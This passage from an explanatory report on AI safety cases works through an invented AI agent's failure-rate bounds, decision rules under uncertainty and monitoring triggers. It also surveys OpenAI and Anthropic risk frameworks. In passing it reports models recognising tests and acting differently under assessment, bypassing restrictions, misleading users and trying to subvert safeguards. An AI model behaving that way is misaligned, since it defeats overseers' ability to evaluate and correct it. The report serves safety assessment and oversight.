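| 0.01 | 59% | 4.4% |
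| 0.1 | 47% | 0.006% |
| 0.5 | 10% | practically zero |
| 1 | 1.1% | practically zero |

As the aversion parameter θ grows, the rule approaches maxmin and allows release only when a shift is practically impossible. Moderate aversion nearly rules out full release but hardly affects the decision on staged release, because the possible losses from staged release are much smaller.

The company has to choose θ, but few people have an intuition for such a number, so it can translate the number into a choice. With θ at 0.1 and a 50% chance of a shift, staged release has an expected value of +1.25 million, but the company would treat it as equivalent to a certain loss of about 0.3 million. If its managers find that too cautious, they should lower θ before they know which option each value favours.

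A simpler compromise is to maximise expected value among the options that keep losses within a hard limit. With a limit of 5 million, the company excludes full release and then chooses staged release if the chance of a shift is below 61%. The limit can lower expected value modestly. If a staged release costs 1 million in delay and the chance of a shift is 1%, full release has an expected value of 6.03 million and staged release about 5.9 million. The company would give up about 135,000 units a month on average to avoid a 1% chance of losing 90 million.

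A company can limit the loss itself, for example with a payment cap, without estimating a probability, as long as the cap works. If it instead limited the probability of a catastrophic loss, it would again be relying on an estimate that it can't test.

### When the rules agree and what they need

In the original decision table, staged release is never worse than full release and is much better after a shift. Every rule therefore ranks it at least as high, and the company can reject full release without estimating the probability of a shift. If staging causes a delay, full release is slightly better when the failure rate stays at its tested level, so the rules no longer all agree.

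Deciding whether to withhold is harder. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects two standards for this. Under the stricter one, an option is preferable only if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The other, maxmin, prefers the option with the higher worst-case expected value. If the company can justify a set in which the chance of a shift never exceeds 61%, staged release beats withholding by both standards. If the chance ranges from 10% to 80% across the set, the stricter standard ranks neither option above the other, and maxmin favors withholding.

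| Rule | Choice for the invented service | What the company must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Staged release if a shift is less than 61% likely | A probability of a shift |
| Maxmin | Withholding, unless the set excludes probabilities above 61% | A set of probabilities |
| Minimax regret | Staged release | Every option and every possible failure rate |
| Info-gap | Staged release, with a required gain | An estimate and a minimum result |
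| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Staged release below 47%, with θ at 0.1 | Probabilities and a degree of aversion |
| Exposure limit | Release with an automatic stop | An affordable loss and working controls |

All these rules also require a value for each outcome, or at least a line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. The company's estimate of 10,000 units per serious failure affects every row. If a failure cost 1,000 units instead, the service would break even at the shifted failure rate, and none of the rules would give a reason to withhold it.

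The rules differ most over irreversible catastrophes. Suppose any release, even a staged one, might cause the disaster of 100 trillion units considered earlier. If the company lists that disaster as a possibility, it must withhold the agent under maxmin and minimax regret however unlikely the disaster is, whereas under expected value it may still release the agent if the disaster is unlikely enough. The company could avoid this result under the first two rules by leaving the disaster off the list as too far-fetched, but it would then be making an unrecorded judgement about a tiny probability.

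## Writing the argument, and what developers now publish

The invented company could argue that its agent is safe to release because it fails seriously in at most 3 runs in 100,000, below the ceiling of 10 in 100,000. This argument rests on an unstated assumption that future use will match the tests, so reviewers have no claim about stability to question. The company can make the assumption visible by restricting the test result to the tested conditions and arguing separately about what may change.

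### A case in six claims

The table fills in such a case for the invented service.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. On the tested mix of tasks, this version fails seriously in at most 3 runs in 100,000 | 100,000 clean runs, and planted failures that the markers caught | Similar runs pass or fail together, markers miss most failures, or the agent recognises tests |
| 2. No familiar situation becomes more than twice as likely, and new kinds of task stay below 0.05% of runs | Quotas for each type of task, and a limit of 5,000 runs a month for untested kinds of customer | Customers change their wording within a type, or existing customers bring new tasks |
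| 3. Within those limits, the failure rate is at most 8.5 in 100,000 | The mixture formula, and 59 clean runs on a random sample of new tasks | New tasks fail more than 5% of the time, or an update changes the agent |
| 4. Serious failures cost at most 5 million units a month | A cap of 10,000 units per failure, and an automatic stop at the 500th | Staff notice failures late, or the agent leaks data that no payment cap covers |
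| 5. The company pauses the agent within an hour of an alarm | Drills, and planted failures every month | The monitor misses more failures than before, or managers overrule it |
| 6. The case expires after two months, or at once if the model, tools or planned volume change | A log of changes, and records of past drift | A supplier updates the model without notice |

The bound of 8.5 allows familiar tasks to fail twice as often as in testing, and new ones to fail 5% of the time, or 5,000 times in 100,000:

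0.9995 × 2 × 3 + 0.0005 × 5,000 ≈ 8.5 serious failures per 100,000 runs.

That is 850 failures a month, which is under the ceiling but nearly three times the tested bound. The company also has to state its confidence that the test bound and the limit on new tasks both hold, which is only 90%. To reach 95%, it can raise its confidence in each to 97.5%. It then needs 72 clean runs on new tasks instead of 59. The test bound rises to 3.7 in 100,000 and the total to 9.9 in 100,000, just under the ceiling.

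Neither total allows for uncertainty about the limits on change. The quotas stop any type of task from more than doubling its share, but a change of wording within a type can still make dangerous requests far more common. The company therefore has to defend the factor of two as a judgement, which a reviewer may reject. The limit on losses doesn't depend on that judgement, because the cap and the automatic stop work at any failure rate, so a reviewer who doubts the company's account of future use could still approve a release. However, at 8.5 failures in 100,000, which is under the ceiling, the stop would end the month's service after about 18 days.

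A monitoring trigger needs a measurement, a time limit and an action. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one that OpenAI uses for training and tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof that the danger is real. OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, so the whole process could take an hour. The invented service handles about 14,000 runs an hour, so a shared flaw that made 1% of them fail would cause about 140 serious failures in that time.

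The company can work out the expiry date from past drift. Suppose that failure rates in its earlier products rose by as much as 8% a month, even when the mix of tasks stayed the same. A bound of 8.5 in 100,000 would then reach the ceiling after about two months, and a bound of 9.9 in less than a week. After the expiry date, the company has to show again that the case holds, even if nobody has found evidence against it.

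### How to set the ceiling

The invented ceiling is the failure rate at which an average run breaks even. The company could instead require the agent to be no worse than the staff it replaces. If those staff make a serious mistake in 5 of every 100,000 tasks, the ceiling drops to 5 in 100,000, and a bound of 8.5 in 100,000 no longer supports a full release. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that such comparisons can be weak because often nobody formally certified the existing system either.

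Aviation regulators based their failure-rate targets on accident records. European guidance for large aircraft cites a rate of about one serious accident per million flying hours, with roughly a tenth of these accidents caused by the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore set a target of 1 in 10 million per flying hour for serious accidents caused by all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failures that could be catastrophic, and allowed each a probability of 1 in a billion per flying hour.

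Dividing a ceiling this way makes it harder to test. If the invented company split its ceiling equally among ten kinds of serious failure, each could occur in at most 1 run in 100,000. Its clean record would show that the total is low enough, but not that each kind stays within its share.

A ceiling on the failure rate also means little without knowing how often the system is used. The target for the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the same as the invented ceiling. If the reactor needed the system once a year, this would allow one failure every 10,000 years on average, while the invented service could have one every 43 minutes.

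British regulators set a ceiling on risk and also require operators to reduce risk below it. The Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public as intolerable. Below that, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a confirmation step would cost the invented company 200,000 units a month and prevent 100 serious failures, a benefit worth 1 million units, the company would have to add it even though the agent already meets its ceiling.

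Feakins and colleagues think this principle can help with existential risk, where multiplying even a negligible probability by the scale of the harm seems to give an infinite result. But a developer still has to estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk, and it has no failure rate to base that estimate on.

Proposed risk limits for frontier AI are hard to apply for the same reason. Buhl and colleagues sketched a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for events with 1,000 or more deaths. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm, but its rules for accepting risk include no maximum probability. The Health and Safety Executive, by contrast, considers industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people intolerable at a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year. To show from accident counts alone that the invented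 service meets even that limit, the company would need about 15,000 years of full use without such an accident.

Developers who can't measure a failure rate often set a capability threshold instead. OpenAI's framework defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. In the highest tier for cyberattacks, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a model is safe.

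OpenAI's leaders later proposed shared limits for all developers, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models exceeded a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Developers can use a capability threshold to decide when to demand more evidence, but it doesn't limit the risk, because two copies of one model have the same perplexity even if only one can move customers' money.

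### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of AI capability. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not internal or external use. They do include one kind of measurement, as OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block training.

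Under other guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

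OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that month, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and reviewers judge whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for its capabilities and access. This standard is qualitative, like the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before deploying it. OpenAI does give a figure for one protection, the ability to cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This limits the harm after someone decides to intervene, but it doesn't limit how long a monitor takes to notice a problem.

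OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework deals most directly with changing risks. The company estimates both severity and probability for several types of risk, but decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. When it accepts a risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. Those conditions could work like the invented company's expiry rule if OpenAI stated them precisely enough for a monitor to check. OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what users may later get a model to do.

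Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a claim-by-claim case. Its argument about misalignment (a model having aims or behaviour that its developer didn't intend) has eight numbered claims, and Anthropic grades most of them in words. For instance, it rates expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and considers unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely".

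Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose a reader takes these words to mean 15% and 30%. If the reader starts from even odds and the four lines are independent, they reduce the probability to about 0.6%. If they all draw on the same evidence, it stays at about 15%. A reader therefore has to know both what the words mean and how much the lines of evidence overlap. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in the newsletter thezvi, METR questioned the risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

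Anthropic lists two limitations that matter for use after release: a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In a draft prospectus quoted in The Business Times' *‘Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity’*, it similarly warns investors that models' awareness of tests is "a significant limitation" on assessing safety, and that some capabilities may come to light only after release, through serious incidents. Limited internal use of a long-running model at OpenAI had already revealed failures that the company's tests missed.

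Developers measure failure rates in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests that the company repeats on successive models, for failures such as bypassing restrictions or misleading users. In one study, models that reasoned a lot about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use such tests to choose the safer of two models, but not to show that either one meets a ceiling on its failure rate.

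Outside assessors will soon check some of OpenAI's claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that four organisations are involved, and that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. If Apollo finds no attempts, readers will need to know how many sessions it examined and how reliably it would have noticed an attempt to put an upper bound on the rate of attempts.

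### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that most research on frontier AI safety cases begins too late. It focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release, and the answer depends largely on developers' failure to find anything wrong with it. Aerospace engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step in the argument. This criticism applies to the invented company, whose clean record doesn't explain why the agent avoids serious failures. Without an explanation, the company has little basis for predicting how a new tool or a new kind of customer will affect the failure rate.

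In established practice, engineers also maintain a safety case until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss this maintenance. Feakins and colleagues object to separate cases for single stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's guidelines are open to this objection because they cover one stage of training, though its November account at least connects the stages through reviews.

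Another criticism is that frontier AI has no settled standards from which to derive detailed safety requirements. Car makers can use the integrity levels in an international standard, which tie the required precautions to the risk. Capability thresholds could play a similar role, but each AI company writes its own. Feakins and colleagues suggest developing common standards for particular hazards, but note that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels too.

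Feakins and colleagues discuss a more basic objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This reply works only if developers begin the case before they know which conclusion they need.

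Lee and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, want developers to regenerate claims and evidence as a system changes, and to link claims to live measurements, because retraining, new data and new tools can all invalidate old evidence. Government bodies or accredited third parties would check each case, and a registry would store approved versions so that auditors could trace changes. Lee and colleagues apply their framework to one real system, which assesses government tenders, so there is little evidence yet of how well the framework would work for a model that changes every few weeks.

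### Whether to use numbers

Feakins and colleagues say the vast majority of analyses in frontier AI safety cases are qualitative, and they accept this as a legitimate method. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with systems this unpredictable. A number can also give false confidence. The invented company's bound of 8.5 in 100,000 looks as solid as its test result, but it includes a factor of two that nobody measured. With a factor of three, the bound would be 11.5 in 100,000 and exceed the ceiling.

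But nobody can check a claim that has no number. If the company had written only that the risk of serious failure was low, 400 failures in the first month would neither confirm nor refute it. With a stated bound of 3 in 100,000, that many failures would show that the tests were misleading or that something had changed, since chance would almost never produce them. OpenAI's deployment simulations could be checked in the same way because the researchers had registered numerical forecasts.

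Authors can make verbal grades easier to check by tying them to probability ranges, as the IPCC did in its 2007 report on climate change, where "very unlikely" means below 10%. On that scale, Anthropic's claim would allow almost a 10% chance of severe and pervasive misalignment, although Anthropic may mean something far lower.

An estimated failure rate is most useful when later events could show it to be wrong. The hypothetical company can estimate a rate for ordinary serious failures because it may see hundreds of them a month. For a mass-casualty event, it could give a wide range and list the findings that would make it raise or lower that range. It should label the range as a judgement so that nobody later multiplies it by a measured rate as if both had come from tests.
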